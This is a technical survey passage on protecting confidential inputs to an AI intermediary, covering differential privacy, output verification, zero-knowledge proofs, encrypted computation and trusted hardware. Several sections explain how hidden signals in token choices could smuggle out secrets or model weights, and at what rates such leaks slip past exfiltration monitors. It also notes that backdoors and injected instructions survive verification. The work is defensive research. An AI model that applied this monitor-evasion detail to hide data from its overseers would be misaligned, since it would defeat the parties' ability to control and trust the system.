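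The formal guarantee is also weak. ε ranged from 16 to 66. Even an ε of 16 lets the odds shift by a factor of nearly 9 million, enough to make an attacker almost certain which of the five candidates is right. The reassuring figures in the table come from the attacks that Thareja and colleagues tried, so they have the same limitation as any other measured leak rate.

The guarantee covers only words labelled as sensitive. An off-the-shelf labelling program missed 3.9% of the sensitive words in the judgments. A business plan would be harder to label, since its most sensitive content may be an idea spread over several pages. Labelling also requires deciding what counts as sensitive, which models often got wrong in the contextual-integrity tests.

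DP-Fusion can also limit the influence of a hostile document. When Thareja and colleagues treated each retrieved passage as its own group, an injected instruction that had worked at least 90% of the time failed every time at three of the settings they tested. An intermediary could treat Bob's whole plan as one group, but that would also limit the plan's proper influence on the verdict.

*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) protects the prompt from the model's provider. It replaces words in the document at random before sending it to the provider, and handles contexts of up to a million tokens. The privacy guarantee is stronger between words with similar meanings than between very different ones. When the answer comes back, a program on the owner's machine restores the original words where it can. The provider sees only the noisy version, but anyone who reads the restored answer gets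 real details from the document. This method would therefore help against the operator of an intermediary but not against the other party.

### Limiting only the forbidden information

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about a protected record, whether or not the information matters. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose a limit called Information Censorship, which counts only forbidden conclusions. They had in mind people who assemble dangerous knowledge from a series of harmless-looking questions. But the definition depends only on the questioner's beliefs and the model's answers, so it applies equally to secrets in the prompt and in the training data.

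Let p be the probability the questioner gives to a forbidden conclusion before the exchange, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p′ log₂(p′ / p)

If the questioner's confidence in a forbidden conclusion rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because the questioner still doesn't believe the conclusion. If several conclusions are forbidden, their leakages add up. A system meets the standard for k questions if the expected leakage stays below a limit ε for any questions and any starting beliefs in a given set. This ε is an amount of information, unlike the ε in differential privacy.

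Glukhov and colleagues give a simple way to meet the leakage limit, ε, for a single question. The system returns the model's answer with probability ε / L and a blank otherwise, where L is the most that any one answer could leak on average. If L is 1 bit and the parties allow 0.1 bits, about nine in ten requests get a blank.

The tenth gets the full answer, including any secret in it. Smith found the same weakness in average leakage. In the coin-toss survey, by contrast, a respondent can plausibly deny every answer.

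Over k questions, the limit grows to kε plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic. In that case, to keep 40 questions within 1 bit in total, the system could allow only 0.025 bits per question and would leave 39 in 40 requests blank. The parties would also have to know L, which for free text means finding the worst possible question.

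Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Under any mechanism that meets the limit, an answer can be very informative to an honest user only if the user wants to know something other than the forbidden information, or if the answer also makes an attacker more confident of some permitted conclusion. An auditor who asks about the quality of a company's code can therefore learn a lot while its finances stay secret. But if the agreed question is whether the company can repay a loan, the answer depends mostly on its finances, so keeping them secret limits what the auditor can learn.

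## Can the parties check that the agreed model produced the output?

Differential privacy protects the parties only if the operator runs the program that adds the noise. An operator who controls the machine could run a different model, change the prompt or write part of the output by hand. The parties therefore need a way to check that the output came from the model, prompt and settings they agreed on.

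Such a check also limits leakage, because fixing a language model's random seed almost fully determines its output. In the earlier example, the choice among four words after "So long and thanks for" had 1.75 bits of entropy, which steganography could exploit. With a fixed seed, the model produces only one of the four, and if the operator substitutes another as a signal, anyone who re-runs the model with that seed can detect the change.

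Someone other than the operator has to choose the seed. Otherwise, the operator could try 1,000 seeds, release the answer it liked best, and convey up to 10 bits through that choice while still passing a perfect check. If the answer relies on differential privacy, the recipients shouldn't know the seed either, because they could use it to reconstruct the random choices that protect the data.

### Why honest re-runs differ

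Two honest runs with the same seed can still differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, including the type of chip, the software version and how the operator divides the work among several chips. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

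The rounding usually doesn't change the chosen token. But when two candidates are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always picked the most probable token.

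Engineers can remove most of this variation by using the same hardware each time and software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this slows the model somewhat. The verifier then only has to check that the two texts are identical. This may suit an intermediary that answers one question for two parties, but commercial services run on a mixture of chips and software.

### Token-DiFR

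Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to check an output despite these small differences. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the program adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. The check works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates the answer in the usual way.
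3. The verifier gives the prompt and the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model. The copy calculates the scores at every position in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating the text.
4. The verifier recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token it would have picked at each position.
5. It measures how far the provider's token fell short of its own choice.
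6. It averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

For candidate i with score ℓᵢ, random number gᵢ and temperature T, the total is zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ. If the provider claims token c, the divergence at that position is

max(z) − z_c

This is zero when the two choices agree and small when the trusted copy scores the provider's token just below its own choice. The verifier caps it so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. Because the trusted copy predicts each token from the provider's preceding text, one early mismatch doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison.

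More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered set-up looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

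| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several types of hardware and so differed from each other. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

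A 100-token explanation from an intermediary is too short to reveal the subtler changes to the model, but this matters less for leakage than it seems. A slightly altered model is hard to detect because it mostly writes the same tokens as the agreed one, and the operator can't use those tokens to send a signal.

The verifier needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. If the model always picks the most probable token, the verifier doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised, and the other three diverged more. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A large divergence therefore isn't evidence of cheating unless the parties have agreed on such details in advance.

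The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* points out that the method can check any logged request after the fact if the provider supports seeds. Karvonen and colleagues recommend random spot checks, which work well for a fault that affects every answer. But a single answer can leak a secret, so an intermediary's verifier should check every answer.

TOPLOC is an earlier method that checks the model's internal calculations. While generating the answer, the provider records a compressed fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same model recalculates those values and compares them with the fingerprint. In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision that Ong and colleagues tried, with no false alarms.

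However, TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the model over it and produce a perfect fingerprint. Their more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, doesn't check this either. Fingerprints are therefore little protection against an operator who hides a message in the wording. At about 65 bits per token, TOPLOC's fingerprint is also larger than the text itself, so it should go only to the verifier.

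### How much room is left

In work from November 2025, revised in March 2026, several members of the DiFR team applied seeded re-runs to a harder case, in which an attacker controls the server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in its ordinary replies. The same reasoning covers an operator who wants to smuggle out Bob's business plan.

They describe the problem as a game:

1. The game generates a random secret of n bits and a random seed.
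2. The attacker on the server, who knows both, writes a reply.
3. The verifier compares the reply with the seed and either blocks it or lets it through.
4. An accomplice outside, who in the harder version also knows the seed, tries to reconstruct the secret from the reply.

A checking rule is secure if it rarely blocks honest replies and the attacker's chance of winning is hardly better than 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing the secret blindly.

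The guarantee holds only if the verifier is honest and leaks nothing itself, and a tamper-proof log records every input, output and seed. The attacker must also not be able to choose the seed or predict which replies the verifier will check, and there must be no side channels such as timing.

The limit on what can get through comes from the same counting argument as for a fixed list of answers. At each position t, the verifier works out the set Aₜ of tokens that honest rounding differences could plausibly have produced. An attacker who stays within these sets can send at most

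Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits, where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. Where only one token is plausible, the position carries nothing. A token outside the set counts as suspicious if it was one of the model's top few choices before the random numbers were added, and as dangerous otherwise. With a cut-off at eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced the attacker's capacity to less than 0.5% of the maximum while flagging fewer than one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. Stealing the weights would therefore take at least 200 times as long.

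This protects a large secret much better than a small one. A 200-fold slowdown can stretch a two-day theft of the weights to over a year. But a 100-token explanation could carry 1,661 bits, and 0.5% of that is still about 8 bits, enough to reveal a diagnosis or a yes-or-no fact about a company's finances.

The figure also comes from ordinary prompts. The researchers say an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties, which would leave more room for a leak. In an AI intermediary, Bob could try this because he writes part of the prompt.

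A false-alarm rate of one token in 10,000 is also a problem for an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested such an alarm, and it went off in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 replies. Each sequence contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. The alarm also missed every sequence from an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker's tokens were suspicious rather than dangerous. The limit on capacity is therefore useful only if someone also acts on a rise in suspicious tokens.

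Blocking every reply that contains a mismatch wouldn't work either, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over many replies. Their monitor looks for mismatches where the verifier's preferred token was well ahead of the next candidate, since rounding rarely explains those. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

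1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight based only on earlier replies. The monitor keeps seven scores for different margins and averages them. If the server is honest, the average isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

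In tests, the monitor caught every sequence from an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor needed at most 250 replies to catch one sending 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but it never caught one sending 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, 250 replies could carry about 2,100 bits, or eight encryption keys.

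The parties should therefore keep the seed away from any software that could tamper with the choice of tokens. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only if the prompts resemble those used for calibration, which is hard to ensure when the parties submit unusual documents.

A more basic problem with all these checks is that whoever re-runs the model needs the whole prompt, including both parties' secrets. Alice can't check the answer this way without reading Bob's plan, so the parties need a verifier they trust as much as they trust the intermediary.

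### Proving the computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In this case, the statement is that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, F the agreed computation, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r the seed.

The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from switching to other weights later. The verifier can then check the proof against this commitment without having the weights or re-running the model.

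Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one recent system in detail:

1. A program converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which every rounding step and every choice of token has exactly one correct result.
2. The operator runs this version and commits to its intermediate values.
3. A method called sumcheck reduces the claim that billions of multiplications are correct to a few checks at random points, where an error would almost certainly show up.
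4. For operations that are awkward to express as multiplications and additions, the operator proves that each pair of input and result appears in an agreed table.
5. A hash of the proof so far supplies the random points, so the operator can't choose convenient ones.

A false proof has a negligible chance of passing. But the parties have to accept the whole-number version as their agreed model, and it doesn't behave quite like the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most probable next token at 86% of positions. For two related models, the whole-number version scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on standard tests.

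Proofs used to be far too slow for this check. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds for the commitments. Ong and colleagues had multiplied these times by 2,000 to estimate the time for 2,000 tokens, which came to about 23 days for the commitments and another 18 for the proofs. Newer systems avoid most of this delay by proving a whole sequence at once.

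*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the first efficient zero-knowledge system to cover every token of a reply. The system proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. At those speeds, a 100-token explanation would take roughly 35 seconds to prove with GPT-2 and 70 with Gemma 3. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raised its speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

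Proving speed varies a lot with the set-up. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the DeepProve software took about 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 525 seconds for a larger version, with only 16 tokens of context. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and a slowdown of 10 to 1,000 times compared with running the model alone.

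Two newer systems handle much larger models. Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which works with Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token.

| System | Largest model | Reported proving speed | Zero-knowledge |
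|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute on one machine | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

The speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. Sable covers every generated token, including the random sampling and where the reply stops. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but by a looser rule than requiring each token to be the most probable one. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and it accepts a reply that the operator has cut short. For an intermediary, these gaps matter more than speed, since the operator can encode information in any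 choice left to it.

Sable's proofs, by contrast, reveal some values from inside the computation, and one proof for a 4,096-token sequence is 135 megabytes, or over a billion bits. Solberg intends Sable for auditors of open-weight models and plans to add a zero-knowledge layer. Sending Alice such a proof with a one-word verdict would defeat the purpose of limiting the verdict to one word.

Other systems need less computation because they check or hide less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks selected paths through the model, and the verifier needs only about 12 milliseconds. But each proof discloses the intermediate values along those paths, and those values depend on the secrets.

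Even a true zero-knowledge proof may be unsafe to pass on to the parties, because a dishonest operator can hide a message in the random numbers that go into it. The zero-knowledge property only stops readers from extracting secrets from an honest operator's proof. A verifier that releases only "valid" or "invalid" would limit the leak to 1 bit. The proof would also have to hide the prompt from that verifier, since the prompt contains both parties' documents.

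### A correct run can still leak

Re-runs and proofs show that the operator carried out the agreed computation, but not that the agreed model or prompt is harmless. If the model's maker trained a backdoor into it, an honest re-run will reproduce the backdoor's output token for token, and a proof of that output will be valid. The same is true if instructions in Bob's document take control of the model, because the agreed model produces that answer when given that document.

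Fixing the seed doesn't reduce what an honest answer reveals either. For someone who knows the seed, the secrets determine the answer, so all of the answer's remaining entropy is information about the secrets. The parties still need to limit the output, for example to a short list of permitted answers.

These checks also don't stop the operator from reading the documents. The operator needs the prompt in readable form to run the model or produce a proof in any of these systems. A copy of Bob's plan could therefore leave the machine by another route even if every token of the answer passed inspection.

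## Can cryptography hide the inputs from whoever runs the model?

Two kinds of cryptography let a machine do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several machines each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own. In homomorphic encryption, one machine works on encrypted data without the key. A language model turns text into numbers and then mostly multiplies and adds them, so in principle either method can run the model without showing the operator Bob's plan.

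### Secret sharing

Many MPC protocols start with secret sharing. Suppose Alice has 6 million, Bob has 9 million, and they want two servers to add the numbers without seeing either number. The servers count in millions and keep only the last two digits of every result, so 106 becomes 6.

1. Alice picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 71, and sends it to the first server. She sends the second server 35, because 71 + 35 = 106, which counts as 6.
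2. Bob splits his 9 in the same way, into 48 and 61.
3. The first server adds its two shares and gets 119, which counts as 19. The second gets 96.
4. They publish these results, which add up to 115, or 15.

The second server's 35 is consistent with every possible fortune from 0 to 99, because each fortune corresponds to exactly one first share and Alice was equally likely to pick any of them. The server therefore learns nothing about the fortune, however much computing power it has. As with the colleagues' average salary, Alice can still work out Bob's figure from the total.

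Multiplying by a known number is just as easy. If each server triples its result, they get 57 and 88, which add up to 145, or 45. When a model's weights are public, the servers can do much of its computation this way, without contacting each other.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the product mixes shares that different servers hold. The usual solution is to prepare two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, and give each server a share of all three. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random, and use

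xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

With x = 6, y = 9, a = 38 and b = 21, c is 98 and the servers reveal 68 and 88. The right-hand side comes to 10,854, which is 54 modulo 100, the same as 6 × 9. Each server can work out its own share of that result. But every such multiplication uses up a prepared set of numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages.

### Homomorphic encryption

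A toy version of homomorphic encryption also needs only small numbers. Let the secret key be 1,001. To encrypt the digit 3, Alice adds a random multiple of the key and a random multiple of 10, for instance 57 × 1,001 + 20 + 3 = 57,080. To decrypt it, she divides by 1,001, takes the remainder, 23, and keeps its last digit, 3. She might likewise encrypt 2 as 34 × 1,001 + 10 + 2 = 34,046.

A server without the key can add the encrypted numbers to get 91,126. Alice divides by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 35, whose last digit, 5, is the answer. If the server multiplies them instead, the remainder is 276 and the answer is 6. Anyone could break this version, but real ones use numbers so large that finding the key is infeasible.

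The multiples of 10 are noise, which grows as the server computes on the encrypted numbers. The two encrypted digits had noise of 20 and 10, and their product has noise of 270. If the server multiplies that product by the encrypted 3 again, the noise exceeds the key and Alice reads 2 instead of 8. Before that happens, the server has to refresh the encrypted number, a slow step called bootstrapping.

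Most systems that run language models on encrypted data use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and calculates with all of them at once. Its results are approximate, and it needs bootstrapping too.

These systems serve one client, who encrypts a prompt and decrypts the answer. An AI intermediary serves two parties, Alice and Bob, and whoever holds the key can read both inputs. They would therefore have to split the key so that neither can decrypt alone. Schemes for this exist, but the speeds reported below are for a single client.

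### Snooping, cheating and colluding

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) both assume a semi-honest server, as homomorphic systems for language models generally do.

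Hiding the data doesn't ensure that the server computes the right thing. If the first server in the addition example published 20 instead of 19, the total would be 16 and nobody could tell. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *Cerium* that homomorphic encryption alone doesn't guarantee a correct result. A cheating server working with whoever decrypts the answer could also leak Bob's plan by returning it, still encrypted, in place of the verdict.

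MPC is also vulnerable to collusion. If the two servers combine their shares of Alice's fortune, 71 and 35, they learn the amount immediately and leave no trace. Homomorphic encryption avoids this risk because the server never has the decryption key.

An ordinary customer has to hope that the two companies running the servers won't collude, but negotiators like Alice and Bob can each run one server themselves. Then only they could collude, and Bob won't help Alice read his own plan.

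### Why language models are so expensive to hide

Language models weigh up earlier tokens with a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores zᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^{zᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{zⱼ}

CKKS can add and multiply but can't calculate exponentials or divide, so the server replaces these steps with long polynomials. A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range, and covering a wider range takes more multiplications and more bootstrapping. In tests from *ROSETTA* (2026), one softmax took 149 seconds on a server processor for scores between −8 and 8, and 234 seconds for scores between −32 and 32. *ROSETTA* reduced these times to about 31 and 70 seconds by switching to a second encryption scheme that looks up values in a table for the hard steps.

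Scores outside the expected range can ruin the result. Two earlier systems broke down completely on Llama-3-8B for this reason. Fan and colleagues' calibration can't guarantee that every input stays in range, so they add safety margins and checks.

In MPC, the main burden is the traffic between servers. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs BERT-large, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on two semi-honest servers. Processing 128 tokens took 3 seconds and required 2.4 gigabytes of messages, after the servers had received 37 gigabytes of prepared material that can be used for only one run. Adding parties makes MPC slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay.

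Generating text multiplies the computation, because a model needs a full pass through all its layers for every token. Ordinary systems save work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Yu and colleagues found a way to keep this cache encrypted, and they report running times 11 to 133 times shorter than an earlier system without such a cache.

### How fast the best systems are

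Most recent progress has been in processing the prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 85 seconds on one graphics processor and 22 seconds on eight. There are fewer figures for generating the reply. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported time |
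|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s to read the prompt, then 33 s per token |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Graphics processor | Under 100 s per token |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Several graphics processors | 43 s to read the prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s to read 128 tokens |
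| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 22 s to read 128 tokens |
| *FuseFSS* (MPC) | BERT-large | 2 RTX PRO 6000s | 3 s to read 128 tokens |

The times per token are approximate. *ROSETTA* rebuilt Yu and colleagues' method in its own software and measured 8 to 10 minutes per token instead of under 100 seconds. Without a graphics processor, *ROSETTA*'s own method needs more than two hours per token.

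Homomorphic encryption requires little interaction between client and server, but the client must supply special keys that let the server compute on encrypted data. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, these keys usually total 10 to 50 gigabytes.

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 homomorphic encryption systems, estimates that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A token that takes about 30 milliseconds without encryption would take about five minutes with it. Only a fifth of the implementations ran standard, unmodified models with the whole prompt encrypted. Park and colleagues' system, for instance, accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. This suits a short secret question about a long public document, but an intermediary has to answer a short public question about long secret documents.

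At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token explanation would take 55 minutes. A one-word verdict takes far less time, because the pass that reads the prompt also gives the scores for the first token of the answer. Keeping the agreed output short therefore limits leakage and also avoids most of the generation time. Two companies that need one verdict on a merger might be willing to wait an hour for it. The more serious limits are that 128 tokens is only about a hundred words and that an 8-billion-parameter model may misjudge the merger.

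### Outsourcing an open-weight model

A faster approach is to keep the difficult steps on a small trusted machine and send only the multiplications to a server. Suppose the trusted machine needs to multiply a secret 6 by a public weight of 3, and both machines keep only the last two digits of each result. The trusted machine adds a random mask, 71, and sends 77 to the server, which multiplies it by 3 to get 231 and returns 31. The trusted machine then subtracts 13, the last two digits of 3 × 71, and gets 18. The 77 reveals nothing about the 6, and the server does ordinary arithmetic at ordinary speed.

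But the client needs to know 3 × 71 to subtract it. For a real model, calculating what to subtract takes as much work as the multiplication the client wanted to avoid.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that uses two servers instead of one. Neither server learns anything about the client's question, even if it cheats, as long as the two don't collude. The client can check the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The servers do no more work than they would for the unprotected model, and the protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier MPC system that couldn't verify results. A client could use Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of storage, compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally.

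Its security also depends on whoever prepares the checking information. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the check is worthless if this party colludes with the server doing the work. If the model's owner prepares the information and also runs a server, the parties must again trust the operator for correctness.

Merbaum and colleagues need only one server. They generate masks from a public code. Anyone can calculate the products of this code with the weights in advance, so the client can remove a mask with little work. To check the server's answer, the client compares a few random combinations of the answer's entries with the values they should have. Before this check, an error-correcting code spreads any mistake over many entries, so the client is very likely to detect even a single wrong number.

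For Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times the size of Llama-3-8B, the trusted machine took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, with masks prepared in advance. The scheme requires a very fast connection between the two machines, because they exchange messages for every matrix multiplication. The client also has to store much more prepared data than in Gupta and colleagues' system. Schemes of this kind are easy to get wrong. Merbaum and colleagues found that an earlier one could leak information about the client's input despite its privacy claim.

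The main problem with using either system for an AI intermediary is that the client starts with the whole prompt in readable form, so Alice can't be the client if the prompt contains Bob's plan. The parties would still need a trusted machine to hold both documents, but with these systems that machine can be small. Merbaum and colleagues suggest one protected by a trusted execution environment (TEE), with ordinary graphics processors doing the heavy computation.

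### What each family of methods gives up

Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to run language models on confidential data, scores five families of methods on performance, utility and fit to the threat model. No family meets more than two of the three criteria. Which one it fails depends on where its security comes from, so better engineering alone is unlikely to fix it. ChainSafe's *Privacy in LLMs*, a summary from Yaluhin's employer, describes the main costs:

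| Family | How it protects the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MPC and homomorphic encryption | The provider computes on data it can't read | 10 to 1,000 times slower |
| TEEs | The model runs in a sealed part of a chip | Trust in the chip maker, scarce hardware |
| Static obfuscation | A fixed secret code scrambles the words | Patient attackers can work out the code |
| Differential privacy | Random noise blurs the data | Worse answers |
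| Hybrid splits | A sealed chip sends masked work to ordinary processors | Delay from constant messages |

The range for cryptography looks optimistic for homomorphic encryption, given Al Badawi and colleagues' factor of 10,000. The scores also reflect how likely companies are to adopt each method, so speed matters a lot. ChainSafe considers the overhead of cryptography hard to justify for a single user with one request, but says it may be worthwhile when several organisations that distrust each other want to compute on their combined data, which is the situation an AI intermediary is in.

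### What encryption can't keep out of the answer

*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes the goal of this research as each side learning nothing about the other's secrets "apart from the final inference results". Even a perfect system delivers those results as computed, including anything the model put into them. A backdoor or an injected instruction can still affect the output under encryption, as it can in an honest re-run, and encryption prevents anyone from reading the documents to look for such instructions. A filter on the model's text would also have to run under encryption, which requires more computation.

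The parties also have to be careful about what they decrypt. You et al. tested their system's accuracy by decrypting the model's final internal values, from which it calculates the scores for the next token. For Llama-3-8B, that is 4,096 numbers per token. A client who wrote the whole prompt can safely see them, but if the prompt contained Bob's plan, Alice could learn far more from them than from a one-word verdict. The prompt-extraction research showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt from the next-token probabilities alone. An intermediary would therefore have to choose among the permitted answers while the scores are still encrypted. That requires finding the highest score, which is another of the nonlinear steps that make encrypted models slow.

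## What does trusted hardware prove, and how has it failed?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts data inside an isolated part of the processor rather than computing on it in encrypted form, so a model can run at close to its normal speed. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this lets one party run the chip (a cloud company), another secure it (a manufacturer such as Intel), and a third control the data (the customer). The parties then have to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator.

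It's easy to treat a TEE's protection as a single promise, but it involves three separate claims:

1. The operator can't look inside.
2. The stated code is running.
3. The stated code releases only what the parties agreed.

Attestation supports the first two claims, because the signed statement identifies the code and shows that the chip is genuine and has its protections switched on. The third claim depends on what happens to the data, so someone has to examine both the code and the model that handle it.

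### One private query, step by step

Meta runs some of WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in TEEs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes what happens to a request:

1. When the server's virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip calculates a hash of its firmware, operating-system kernel and start-up settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The measured software then checks the hash of everything it loads afterwards, including the application, the model and the system prompt.
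2. The user's phone contacts the server and sends a nonce, a random number it uses only once.
3. The TEE creates a new pair of keys. The public key can go to anyone, but the private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The security processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, and hashes that cover the public key and the nonce.
5. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that the nonce is its own, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the software appears in a public log.
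6. The phone and the TEE agree on a session key, and the phone sends its encrypted request. Meta's other servers can pass the request along but can't read it.
7. The TEE decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back. It keeps nothing after the session.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key in the signed report stops the operator from substituting its own machine, because that machine wouldn't have the matching private key.

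With an AI intermediary, Alice and Bob would each run these checks on the same TEE before sending their plans. WhatsApp also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address so that Meta can't steer one person's messages to a compromised server. That safeguard would help Alice and Bob less if a machine served only them, because its operator would already know whose secrets were on it.

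### From a fingerprint to code people can read

A matching hash shows Alice which program the TEE is running, but not what that program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore recommends making the source code available to all the parties, so they can check that it doesn't leak anyone's data.

The parties also have to know that the program in the TEE was built from that source code. Whoever compiles it, or an attacker who breaks into the build system, could add something. With a reproducible build, the same source always gives exactly the same program, so Alice and Bob can each compile it and compare their results with the published version. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging. If the build isn't reproducible, experts can compare the program with its source using analysis tools, or the parties can use a version that an outside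 group has already checked.

An operator could publish a harmless program and run a different one for a chosen customer. If the customer's device refuses any software that isn't in a public log, the operator has to list the malicious version where researchers can find it. The log doesn't prevent cheating, and it helps expose it only if someone examines the listed software.

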